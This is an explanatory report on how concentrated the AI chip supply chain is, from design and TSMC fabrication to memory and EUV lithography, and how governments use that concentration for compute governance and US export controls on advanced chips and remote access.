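# AI chip market concentration and compute governance

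## How AI chips are made and why so few companies make them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The computing power these chips supply is called "compute", and it is one of the three technical inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and early 2023.

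Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring who has compute and what they use it for. Several governments already practise it. In October 2022, for example, the United States prohibited companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. Such controls depend on the industry being unusually concentrated. A handful of companies design most AI chips, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that controlling them also controls the later stages. An AI chip passes through several chokepoints before it reaches a data centre.

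### From a design file to a server

Engineers at a chip designer, a company that designs chips and has others manufacture them, start by describing the circuit in code. Electronic design automation software helps them turn the code into a layout of billions of transistors, simulate it and check it for faults. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply most of this software. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, many of them from the British company Arm. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin found from industry data of about 2021 that American firms hold more than nine-tenths of the market for the software, and that American firms and Arm together hold more than nine-tenths of the market for the blocks. She still doubts that design makes a durable chokepoint, because software and intellectual property are easier to pass on than machines, and because China, among others, already has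 a meaningful share of the wider market for designing processors.

Nvidia is by far the largest designer of AI chips for sale, and AMD is its main rival. Google, Amazon and other cloud companies also design AI chips, often with a company such as Broadcom or Marvell, which turns a customer's specification into a design that a factory can make. None of these companies owns a factory for advanced processors, so they send their finished designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies.

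The foundry first needs photomasks, the stencils that carry the circuit patterns. A silicon wafer then goes through the same cycle many times over several months. In each cycle, one tool deposits a thin film of material, a lithography scanner uses light to project a mask's pattern onto it, and other tools etch the pattern in and clean away the residue. The finished wafer holds dozens of dies, pieces of processed silicon that each become the core of one chip. Each generation of this technology is labelled in nanometres. The label once gave the size of the smallest features but now only ranks the generations. Advanced AI chips need the 7-nanometre generation or a later one. TSMC dominates production at these generations. Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge factories but have far less of the AI business.

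TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners. According to figures Lin quotes, a scanner is roughly the size of a bus and costs about $150 million. The technology took decades to develop. Restricting ASML's sales would affect chip supply more slowly than restricting TSMC's, because scanners run for years. Withholding new ones limits who can add capacity but has little effect on who receives this year's chips. A government's control is also weaker than ASML's monopoly suggests, because older deep ultraviolet scanners, which ASML and Nikon of Japan make, can reach 7 nanometres, though less efficiently. According to press reports, the Chinese foundry SMIC used them to make chips for Huawei's phones. A few companies also dominate other steps in chipmaking. Two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Screen, make nearly all the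 machines that coat wafers for advanced scanners, while Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States lead in most of the tools for depositing and etching.

Designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, right beside the processor die, which would otherwise sit idle much of the time for lack of data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one finished chip. TSMC does much of this work itself, and packaging companies known as OSATs, such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, also assemble and test chips. Foxconn, Quanta, Supermicro and others then build the chips into servers, often eight to a machine or several dozen to a rack, and ship them to data centres.

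Each company along this route can know different things about the chips, which matters when deciding where to place a check. The designer knows what the chip can do and who ordered it. The foundry has the layout and counts the wafers, but it may never learn who will use the chips. The packaging company handles the processor and its memory together, and the server maker has a delivery address.

### What governments want from compute

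Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance under visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who has compute and what they use it for. Outsiders can estimate much of this from published information because AI supercomputers are hard to build in secret. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and of the existence and location of computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so ownership records alone would often not show who is using them. For this reason, some people have proposed that cloud companies identify their customers and report unusually large jobs.

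Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government can expand access, as the United States and Britain do when they fund computing centres for academic researchers, or restrict it, as with export limits. Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule. The simplest response is to cut off the offender's access to compute, which is also a form of allocation. More technical proposals include limits on the connections between chips, to prevent anyone from joining too many into one system, and locks that several parties must agree to open before a large training run. Sastry and colleagues offer these as sketches and disagree about which would be desirable at all.

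### Four properties, one of which can disappear

In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue for governing compute largely on the grounds that a state can control it in practice. The longer paper by Sastry and colleagues attributes this to four properties.

Large-scale AI compute is detectable because it needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity. A system of eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and even when a data centre is visible, it is hard to tell whether its machines are training a model or hosting websites.

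Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same second of its time. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy can make another. Compute is quantifiable too, because an inspector can count chips and rate each by its operations per second, its memory and the speed of its links to other chips. There is no comparable way to count talent. However, these measurements describe hardware and are only a rough guide to what a model can do.

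Those three properties come from the physical nature of hardware and would hold however many companies made AI chips. The fourth, a concentrated supply chain, is a fact about the market, and Sastry and colleagues accept that it could change. They describe it as strengthening the other three. The owner of a chip can refuse to share it, but shutting a buyer out of AI chips altogether takes the cooperation of every seller, which a government might get from one foundry but could hardly get from fifty. New chips are also easier to detect, because the production records of a few factories cover every chip before anyone can hide it, and easier to count when most belong to a few product lines with known specifications. Because supply is slow to expand, a buyer whom the existing suppliers turn away cannot simply wait for a new one.

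This helps only with chips that have not yet left the factory. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold and distributed. He also points out that, however the supply chain is arranged, a frontier model that may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can then run on a cluster of only a few. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, by estimates that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. Concentration therefore offers far more control over the training of large models than over the use of finished ones.

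### Why challengers lost

Few foundries make leading-edge chips because a factory costs tens of billions of dollars and the knowledge of how to run one takes decades to build up. It is harder to explain why chip design is also concentrated, since anyone with enough money can license the design software and send a finished design to TSMC. Many companies have done so, but most have failed to take much business from Nvidia.

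Software is the usual explanation for Nvidia's dominance. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, runs only on the company's own chips. For a decade, most machine-learning frameworks relied on CUDA and performed best on Nvidia hardware, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A customer who changes supplier therefore has to adapt and retest working code. SemiAnalysis also argued that the PyTorch 2.0 framework and OpenAI's Triton programming language had begun to reduce this dependence on CUDA.

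High upfront costs make it harder still to enter the market. A designer must pay for engineers, software licences, masks and prototypes before it sells anything, and a single leading-edge design can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A newcomer cannot spread that cost over as many chips as Nvidia does, and must spend again within a year or two to compete with Nvidia's next chip. It also has to find manufacturing capacity and memory. TSMC and the memory makers cannot expand quickly, and customers who commit to large orders far in advance are better placed to get what is available. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) argues more broadly that scarcity gives market power to the companies that already control the supply. Potential customers are also few, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, and all three design their own accelerators.

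Graphcore, based in Bristol, England, met several of these obstacles. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded it in 2016 to make a chip they called an intelligence processing unit, which TSMC manufactured. Microsoft agreed in 2019 to buy the chips for its cloud. Graphcore raised almost $700 million in total, including $222 million in 2020 at a valuation of $2.77 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). But its revenue for 2021 was only £4.5 million, and by October 2022 the Microsoft deal had collapsed, according to UKTN (2022), which cited The Times. In 2022 the company took in $2.7 million and lost $205 million. It cut its staff by a fifth, to 494, and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea, according to insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024), which cited Reuters.

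On 11 July 2024 Graphcore announced that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had bought it. Neither company disclosed the price, but press estimates went up to about $600 million, and an investor put it at around £400 million ($517 million), according to Jon Peddie Research's *SoftBank buys Graphcore*. Both figures are less than investors had put into Graphcore.

Observers disagree about how good Graphcore's chip was. Jon Peddie Research's *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank* attributes the failure to CUDA and to switching costs that no architectural advantage could have overcome. XPU.pub says the chip beat Nvidia's on some workloads and lost on others, its software was less complete, and its design was poorly suited to the ever-larger models of the time. SemiAnalysis' *Graphcore Looks Like A Complete Failure In Machine Learning Training Performance* (2021) complained that Graphcore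 sold twice the silicon for almost the same price as Nvidia. On that evidence, Graphcore is a good example of a small company that could not earn enough on one chip to pay for the next, but a poor example of a better chip losing to better software. It also tells us little about the competition for capacity, since Graphcore had access to TSMC's services and its processor did not connect directly to external memory.

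US export rules forced Graphcore out of the Chinese market, according to Tweakers' *Britse AI-chipfabrikant Graphcore wordt overgenomen door SoftBank*. Such controls work better when few companies design chips, and in this case they also took customers away from one of the challengers. Graphcore is still in business. SoftBank put another $457 million into it in April 2026, according to Digital Today, which cited CNBC. That is not far below the lower estimate of what SoftBank paid for the whole company, and it suggests that a challenger with a rich enough owner can survive years of losses.

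The number of AI chip designers may therefore grow while TSMC remains the only foundry that can make their chips. A control feature built into Nvidia's chips covers much of the market today, but would cover less as rivals won customers. A check at TSMC would still cover those rivals' chips as long as they had no other foundry to use. A requirement that cloud companies report large training runs does not depend on who designed or manufactured the chips. Evaluating any control, existing or proposed, requires knowing whether it relies on there being few designers, one foundry, or neither.

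## Measuring concentration and choosing where to act

To decide where to place a control, a government needs to know how few suppliers each layer of the industry has and whether it can act on them. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier has an HHI of 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers has an HHI of 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same HHI. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

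### Choosing the unit

The shares can be shares of chips, of computing power or of money spent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, publishes estimates of all three for the main designers. For the third quarter of 2024, its figures give these shares in per cent:

| Designer | Chips | Computing power | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 47 | 61 | 80 |
| Google | 25 | 13 | 7 |
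| Amazon | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| AMD | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Huawei | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| HHI, from unrounded shares | 3,200 | 4,200 | 6,500 |

Nvidia's share of the same chips is less than half by one measure and four-fifths by another, and the index is twice as high by the second measure. The first two columns probably understate Nvidia's share, because Epoch's early estimates for Amazon were too high. Epoch first estimated that Amazon had produced 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in total, but Amazon later disclosed 1.4 million.

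A count of chips gives a weak chip the same weight as a strong one. About 25 per cent of the chips Nvidia sold that quarter were H20s, a weakened model for the Chinese market, but they supplied only 5 per cent of the computing power it sold. Spending leaves out much of the compute of companies that design chips for their own use, because the price of a bought chip includes the designer's profit. Nvidia's customers paid about $25,000 for an H100. Google, which designs its own TPUs, paid Broadcom about $6,000 for a TPU v5p, which has a little under half the H100's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon because of its TPUs.

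Nvidia's share is even higher when calculated from company accounts. According to Epoch AI's review, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing products in its fiscal year to January 2025. AMD reported more than $5 billion from AI chips in 2024, and Broadcom's statements imply $8 billion to $8.5 billion from custom accelerators, most of them Google's. Nvidia therefore earned almost 90% of the three companies' combined revenue from these products, although its figure includes some server parts, software and cloud services.

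Revenue is the right unit for studying Nvidia's power over prices, but a government that wants to control who has compute should measure computing power. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divided by the H100's figure. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

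The unit is imperfect because it relies on designers' published specifications and ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running a finished model. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. The sales estimates are also rough, and the upper end of most of their 90 per cent intervals is about twice the lower end.

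### The index for each layer

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments in H100-equivalents for the fourth quarter of 2025: Nvidia 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint by a single economist, collects 2025 market estimates for packaging, memory and lithography.

| Layer | Shares in per cent | Squares | HHI |
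|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia 65.5, Google 21.6, AMD 5.0, Amazon 4.9, Huawei 2.9 | 4,290 + 467 + 25 + 24 + 8 | 4,814 |
| Advanced fabrication of AI chips | TSMC 97.1, other 2.9 | 9,428 + 8 | 9,436 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90 | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57, 22 and 21 | 3,249 + 484 + 441 | 4,174 |
| EUV lithography | ASML 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The index for chip design corresponds to a market of about two equal-sized companies. It is robust to errors in the data. Designers outside the count, such as Meta, Microsoft and Cerebras, probably hold less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. If they had a tenth of sales, every other share would shrink by a tenth and the index would fall to about 3,900. If Google's true output were one and a half times the estimate, the index would be about 4,400.

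Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s and double the previous quarter's shipments. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter doubles every nine months. If that trend held, the quarterly total had reached about 9 million H100-equivalents, and Google's share was about 22 per cent, much the same as at the end of 2025.

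The fabrication figure requires more inference. Akimitsu gives only Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic chip production, 92 per cent, which goes back to a 2021 source and covers all of Taiwan rather than a single company. That share squared is 8,464. The table instead relies on TSMC making the processors for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which together supplied 97.1 per cent of the computing power in the design row. It counts Huawei's chips as made elsewhere.

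The packaging figure depends on how the market is defined. It covers CoWoS, TSMC's method of placing processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. If a rival's method could do the same job, the real market would be wider and the index lower.

The index also depends on whether shares are counted by company or by country. In chip design software, three companies hold 74 per cent of the market and the index is 2,030, only just above the American threshold. But in Lin's older data, American suppliers together hold 96 per cent, which alone contributes 9,216 to an index calculated by country. A government that wants to restrict the software cares mostly about the country figure, because it has authority over all its own companies at once.

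Published indices can also measure something other than market shares. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a network study, counts business relationships, so a contract for ten chips weighs as much as one for a million. Its index for computing hardware is 0.054, or 540 on the usual scale, which would suggest an open market if it measured market shares. The study still ranks hardware as the most concentrated part of the AI industry.

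### What a usable chokepoint needs

The index squares market shares, so it barely registers small suppliers, even though they matter a great deal to a buyer whom the large suppliers have turned away. AMD adds only 25 points to the index for chip design, but in one quarter it shipped the equivalent of 226,000 H100s, enough for eleven clusters of 20,000 chips. A control meant to deny compute therefore has to cover small suppliers too.

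The suppliers must also be within the government's legal reach. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, and the index for gallium is 9,804, higher than for any layer in the table except EUV lithography. Washington cannot use this concentration, but Beijing has, by putting gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banning them to the United States in 2024.

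A high market share also gives little leverage if buyers can quickly find or build a substitute. Japan makes 88 per cent of the machines that handle wafers, but Lin points out that these are relatively simple and that at least five other countries make them. American companies have a 90 per cent share of the tools that heat wafers rapidly, which are a much better chokepoint because several steps of chipmaking depend on them.

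Someone must be able to count what the layer produces, and the count must be a useful measure of AI chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. An inspector counting wafers at TSMC would therefore be counting mostly phone and computer chips, and would have to look at the designs to identify the AI chips. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI chips, so counting either comes close to counting AI chips.

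Finally, a government must be willing to accept harms such as lost sales, higher prices and retaliation. How far prices rise depends on the input's share of the product's cost. If C is the cost of a product, p the price of one input and θ that input's share of the cost, then ∂ln C/∂ln p = θ, so a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components by the end of 2025. A 10 per cent rise in memory prices would thus raise the cost of components by about 6 per cent. For an input such as gallium, θ is close to zero, so a tax or quota that only raised its price, even by a lot, would barely affect a chipmaker. A complete loss of supply, however, could stop production.

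The ratings below are judgements based on these tests, made from the US government's point of view. A Dutch or South Korean official would rate legal reach and cost differently.

| Layer | Within legal reach | No quick substitute | Countable output | Bearable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Strong, except for Huawei | Weak: large buyers can commission their own chips | Medium: few product lines, but uncertain volumes | Medium: American companies lose the sales |
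| Advanced fabrication | Medium: TSMC is Taiwanese but uses American tools | Strong | Medium: few factories, but most wafers are not for AI | Medium: low for a few refused customers, high for a broad ban |
| Advanced packaging | Medium: mostly TSMC | Medium: capacity grows faster than in fabrication | Strong | Medium: depends on how scarce capacity is |
| High-bandwidth memory | Medium: two South Korean companies and one American | Strong | Strong | Strong during a shortage, medium otherwise |
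| EUV lithography | Medium: needs Dutch agreement | Strong below 7 nanometres, weaker at 7 | Strong: few, very large machines | Medium: ASML loses sales |

No layer does well on every test, and doing well on one test cannot make up for failing another. Fabrication is the best place to stop a particular customer, because a refused customer cannot get an equally advanced chip made elsewhere. Memory is the best place to check how many AI chips the industry is making. Limiting access to EUV scanners is the surest way to keep a country from building its own leading-edge factories, but it works slowly.

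### How the memory shortage changes the ratings

Scarcity differs from concentration and changes much faster. In late 2024 and early 2025, advanced packaging was the scarcest component, and the four large American designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. By the end of 2025, TSMC had expanded, the four were taking 80 to 85 per cent of the larger supply, and memory had become the bottleneck.

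Epoch AI attributes the memory shortage to rising American demand, which more than absorbed the supply that China could no longer buy. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US controls effectively closed that market. Meanwhile, American designers were moving to chips with more memory, such as Nvidia's B300, which has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. In the second half of 2025, the four designers used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. By May 2026 all three manufacturers had effectively sold out, and Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV scanners to equip them.

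The shortage makes it cheap to keep memory from China, because a manufacturer that may not sell a stack to a Chinese company can sell it to an American one. Once supply catches up, the same rule will cost manufacturers sales, and South Korea will have more reason to object to it. The memory makers' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how firmly they support the controls.

The memory shortage also complicates decisions about finished chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, recent US policy on exporting the H200 to China requires proof that the sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. That is hard to prove during the shortage, because two H200s contain about as much memory as one B300.

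### Watching a network and cutting someone off

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for the leverage that such networks give to states. As Akimitsu summarises their argument, a state with legal authority over the central points of an economic network can use them against others in two ways. It can gather information from what passes through them (the "panopticon effect"), and it can deny an adversary access (the "chokepoint effect").

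It is possible both to deny access to compute and to monitor it in the AI chip industry. Denial works only if the buyer has no quick substitute. Monitoring requires jurisdiction and output that can be counted, but it can work even where substitutes exist, as long as buyers have no strong reason to switch. Chip design is therefore a reasonable place to collect information, even though it is a poor place to deny compute.

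Records from several layers are most useful together. Suppose a foundry ships enough dies for 100,000 AI chips to a packaging company, but the memory makers' records show enough memory for only 80,000. The remaining dies may be spares, or they may have gone to a customer who appears in nobody's records. An official with access to the records of TSMC and the three memory makers could ask about the difference. Epoch already does something similar from outside the companies, comparing its estimates of chip sales with the supply of wafers, packaging and memory.

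The two uses also conflict. A company that loses access to TSMC stops sending it orders, so the government can no longer use them to learn what the company is building. The company may also return under another name, which makes the records misleading as well as incomplete. Even customers who still have access may start looking for a supplier whose records the US government cannot see. A government that mainly wants information should therefore set conditions that most buyers can meet, and refuse access only in the few cases where the compute itself is the danger.

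### The dangers of relying on so few suppliers

The concentration that gives governments this leverage could also cause them to lose it. The index treats fabrication and packaging as separate layers, but both depend heavily on Taiwan, where an earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop both at the same time. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

Research on earlier disruptions suggests that the damage would spread widely. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016, cited in Akimitsu) found that natural disasters that hit suppliers caused large losses for their customers, especially when the input was specialised and hard to replace. Advanced AI processors are highly specialised inputs. Another study traced the effects of the 2011 earthquake in Japan from company to company until they were visible in the economy as a whole.

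A halt in Taiwan would also cut off the supply of new chips, the main target of compute governance. The designers that Epoch AI tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about half of everything they had sold since 2022. While output grows this fast, a control on new chips covers most of the world's AI compute within a year or two. If production stopped, such a control would apply to almost nothing, and governments would have to track chips already sold, which is harder. They would at least know roughly where those chips are, since customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

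Factories outside Taiwan would reduce this danger, but their effect on control depends on who owns them. If TSMC builds them, one company still sees nearly every order, and the index by company does not change. If rivals build them, the index falls along with the risk, but Barnett warns that new chips would become substantially harder to track. A government that wants both a secure supply and a check at the foundry should therefore prefer new TSMC factories outside Taiwan to new foundry companies, although it would remain just as dependent on TSMC.

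Allies may also refuse to cooperate. Of the five layers, American companies mainly control only chip design. A control may need more than one government's support, as with the older immersion lithography scanners. According to Lin's data, ASML made 91 per cent of them and Nikon 9 per cent, which gives an index of 8,362. If the Netherlands had restricted exports and Japan had not, Chinese foundries could have turned to Nikon. Both countries did impose controls, but either can reconsider, and their own companies bear much of the cost of a policy that the United States wanted first.

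China can raise that cost. After it restricted gallium, the price outside China rose sharply, and an ally that depends on Chinese minerals has to expect similar treatment. The United States can get around an ally's refusal by extending its own rules to foreign factories, on the ground that they depend on American tools and software. This works for as long as those factories cannot do without the American technology.

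## Setting export limits that reach foreign factories

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and other Asian companies assemble them into servers. An American law that applied only to goods leaving the United States would miss nearly all of these chips. To write a useful export control, a government has to decide which chips need a licence, which buyers and countries the requirement applies to, and how to make foreign companies obey it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes these decisions, and it writes and enforces the controls. BIS has revised its rules repeatedly since October 2022, often because buyers had found a way round the previous version.

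### Which chips need a licence

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which it derives from the manufacturer's own performance claims:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × length of the numbers in bits

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, so the formula starts with a 2. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

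A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid, because a buyer could join many smaller chips together. In October 2023 BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Only dies with the transistor designs of the more advanced generations count towards the area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, but the density would still be 19.4. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out the thresholds. A chip needs a licence if it meets the conditions in any row:

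| Category in the regulation | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The quartered H100 falls under the second row. A designer can still avoid every row by spreading modest performance over a large die. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 and a die of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.9 and needs no licence under these tests. Nvidia designed the H20 along these lines. A buyer would need seven such chips to match an H100's computing power, and each would take up about as much of a wafer as an H100, so the threshold makes compute more expensive without cutting it off. Like the H100-equivalent, TPP leaves out memory.

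### Which buyers need one

The October 2022 rule applied mainly to China, so Chinese companies could still buy through a foreign subsidiary or from a dealer in a third country. A year later BIS extended the requirement to about forty more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also added a headquarters test, described in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The test covers any company, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The regulations list 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as Country Group D:5. "Covered companies" below are those that meet this test.

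BIS can approve or refuse exports that require a licence, so the effect of the requirement depends largely on how it reviews applications. In 2023 it presumed refusal for China and approval for most of the newly added countries. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The conditions include limiting shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American users, and requiring the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). A change in review policy can therefore make a practically unobtainable chip obtainable without any change in the thresholds.

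### Why a factory in Taiwan obeys

A country's export law normally covers goods made there or containing its parts. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the foreign direct product rule also gives BIS authority over an item made entirely abroad, with no American content, if the item is the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment based on them.

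Suppose TSMC makes a chip above the thresholds for a British designer, and a dealer in Singapore wants to sell it to a company in Shanghai. The chip has never been in the United States. But TSMC processed the wafer with tools from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and the designer probably used software from Synopsys or Cadence. The dealer therefore needs a licence from BIS. Putting the chip into a foreign-made server does not change this.

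The United States cannot send inspectors into a Taiwanese factory on its own authority, but it can stop American companies from supplying that factory with machines, spare parts and software. A leading-edge foundry could not run for long without these supplies, and the rule weakens as that dependence falls. If a foundry replaced all its American tools and software, its chips would fall outside the rule's legal definition. The definition may still cover a foundry that the United States has already cut off from the best equipment, as it has tried to do with China's SMIC, but such a foundry has less to lose by ignoring the rule.

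The rule can work even if TSMC is not the only advanced foundry, because it would also cover a rival in Japan or South Korea that used American tools. It relies instead on concentration in toolmaking and design software, where American companies have a high share. One dominant foundry still makes enforcement easier, because BIS has fewer companies to persuade and watch.

### The rule that BIS did not enforce

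Countries not on the October 2023 list could import chips freely, and some of those chips went on to China. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions. One exemption allowed each customer to receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Other provisions set caps for countries, approved trusted data-centre operators and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models.

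Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that this design gives BIS bargaining power. If every operator needs BIS's permission, BIS can require operators in return to track their chips and report where they are. If BIS only restricted a list of countries, it would not have this leverage over operators elsewhere. But the rule also restricted many friendly countries, and their governments objected, as did the chip industry.

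In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this left companies unsure about the parts that had only restated older guidance. BIS later clarified that some earlier controls still applied, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad. The headquarters test already required a licence to sell such a company a controlled chip, but it was much less clear whether the company could rent one.

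### Renting what one may not buy

By then renting had become a large business. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers of advanced American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

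BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this trade by controlling the supply of hardware. Suppliers need a licence to supply controlled chips to a foreign data centre if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that it gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules say AI.

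According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, are enough to exceed the threshold, as are 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, or four racks of 72. In eight-chip servers, the 758 H100s would draw just under one megawatt before cooling and networking, whereas in May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The new threshold is less than half of what one customer could have imported in a year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule.

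Consider how the rule would apply to a Japanese cloud company that orders Nvidia servers for a data centre in Osaka and already has Chinese customers:

1. The server seller asks for the results of the cloud company's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the company refuses or cannot answer, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt.
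2. The seller adds up the compute available to covered companies. It has to include "linked data centers", sites that share work over a network as a single system. If the company rents Chinese customers 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 more at a linked site, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the sale needs a licence.
3. If the total is below the threshold, the seller can deliver without a licence under this part of the rule. It must warn the cloud company that a later change of use could require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.
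4. If the cloud company later rents more chips to Chinese customers and crosses the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the hardware. The cloud company itself then needs the licence, although the chips have not moved.

BIS decides applications case by case. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train models for a covered company or supply models to one. A seller in California may therefore have to find out what its customer's customers are doing for other companies.

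A buyer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. If the sites were separate, no operator would exceed 12,000,000 TPP, yet the buyer would have 7,000 chips. These would be of limited use for one large training run, which needs fast links between chips, but good for running finished models. No operator would see the whole pattern, and BIS could see it only by comparing the customer records of all ten, which the rule leaves with the companies until BIS asks for them.

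The rule exempts compute that covered companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may not generate new content. Compliance is difficult to check because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. An operator would have to monitor what the chips are running, or at least look for signs of training, such as thousands of chips exchanging data continuously for weeks.

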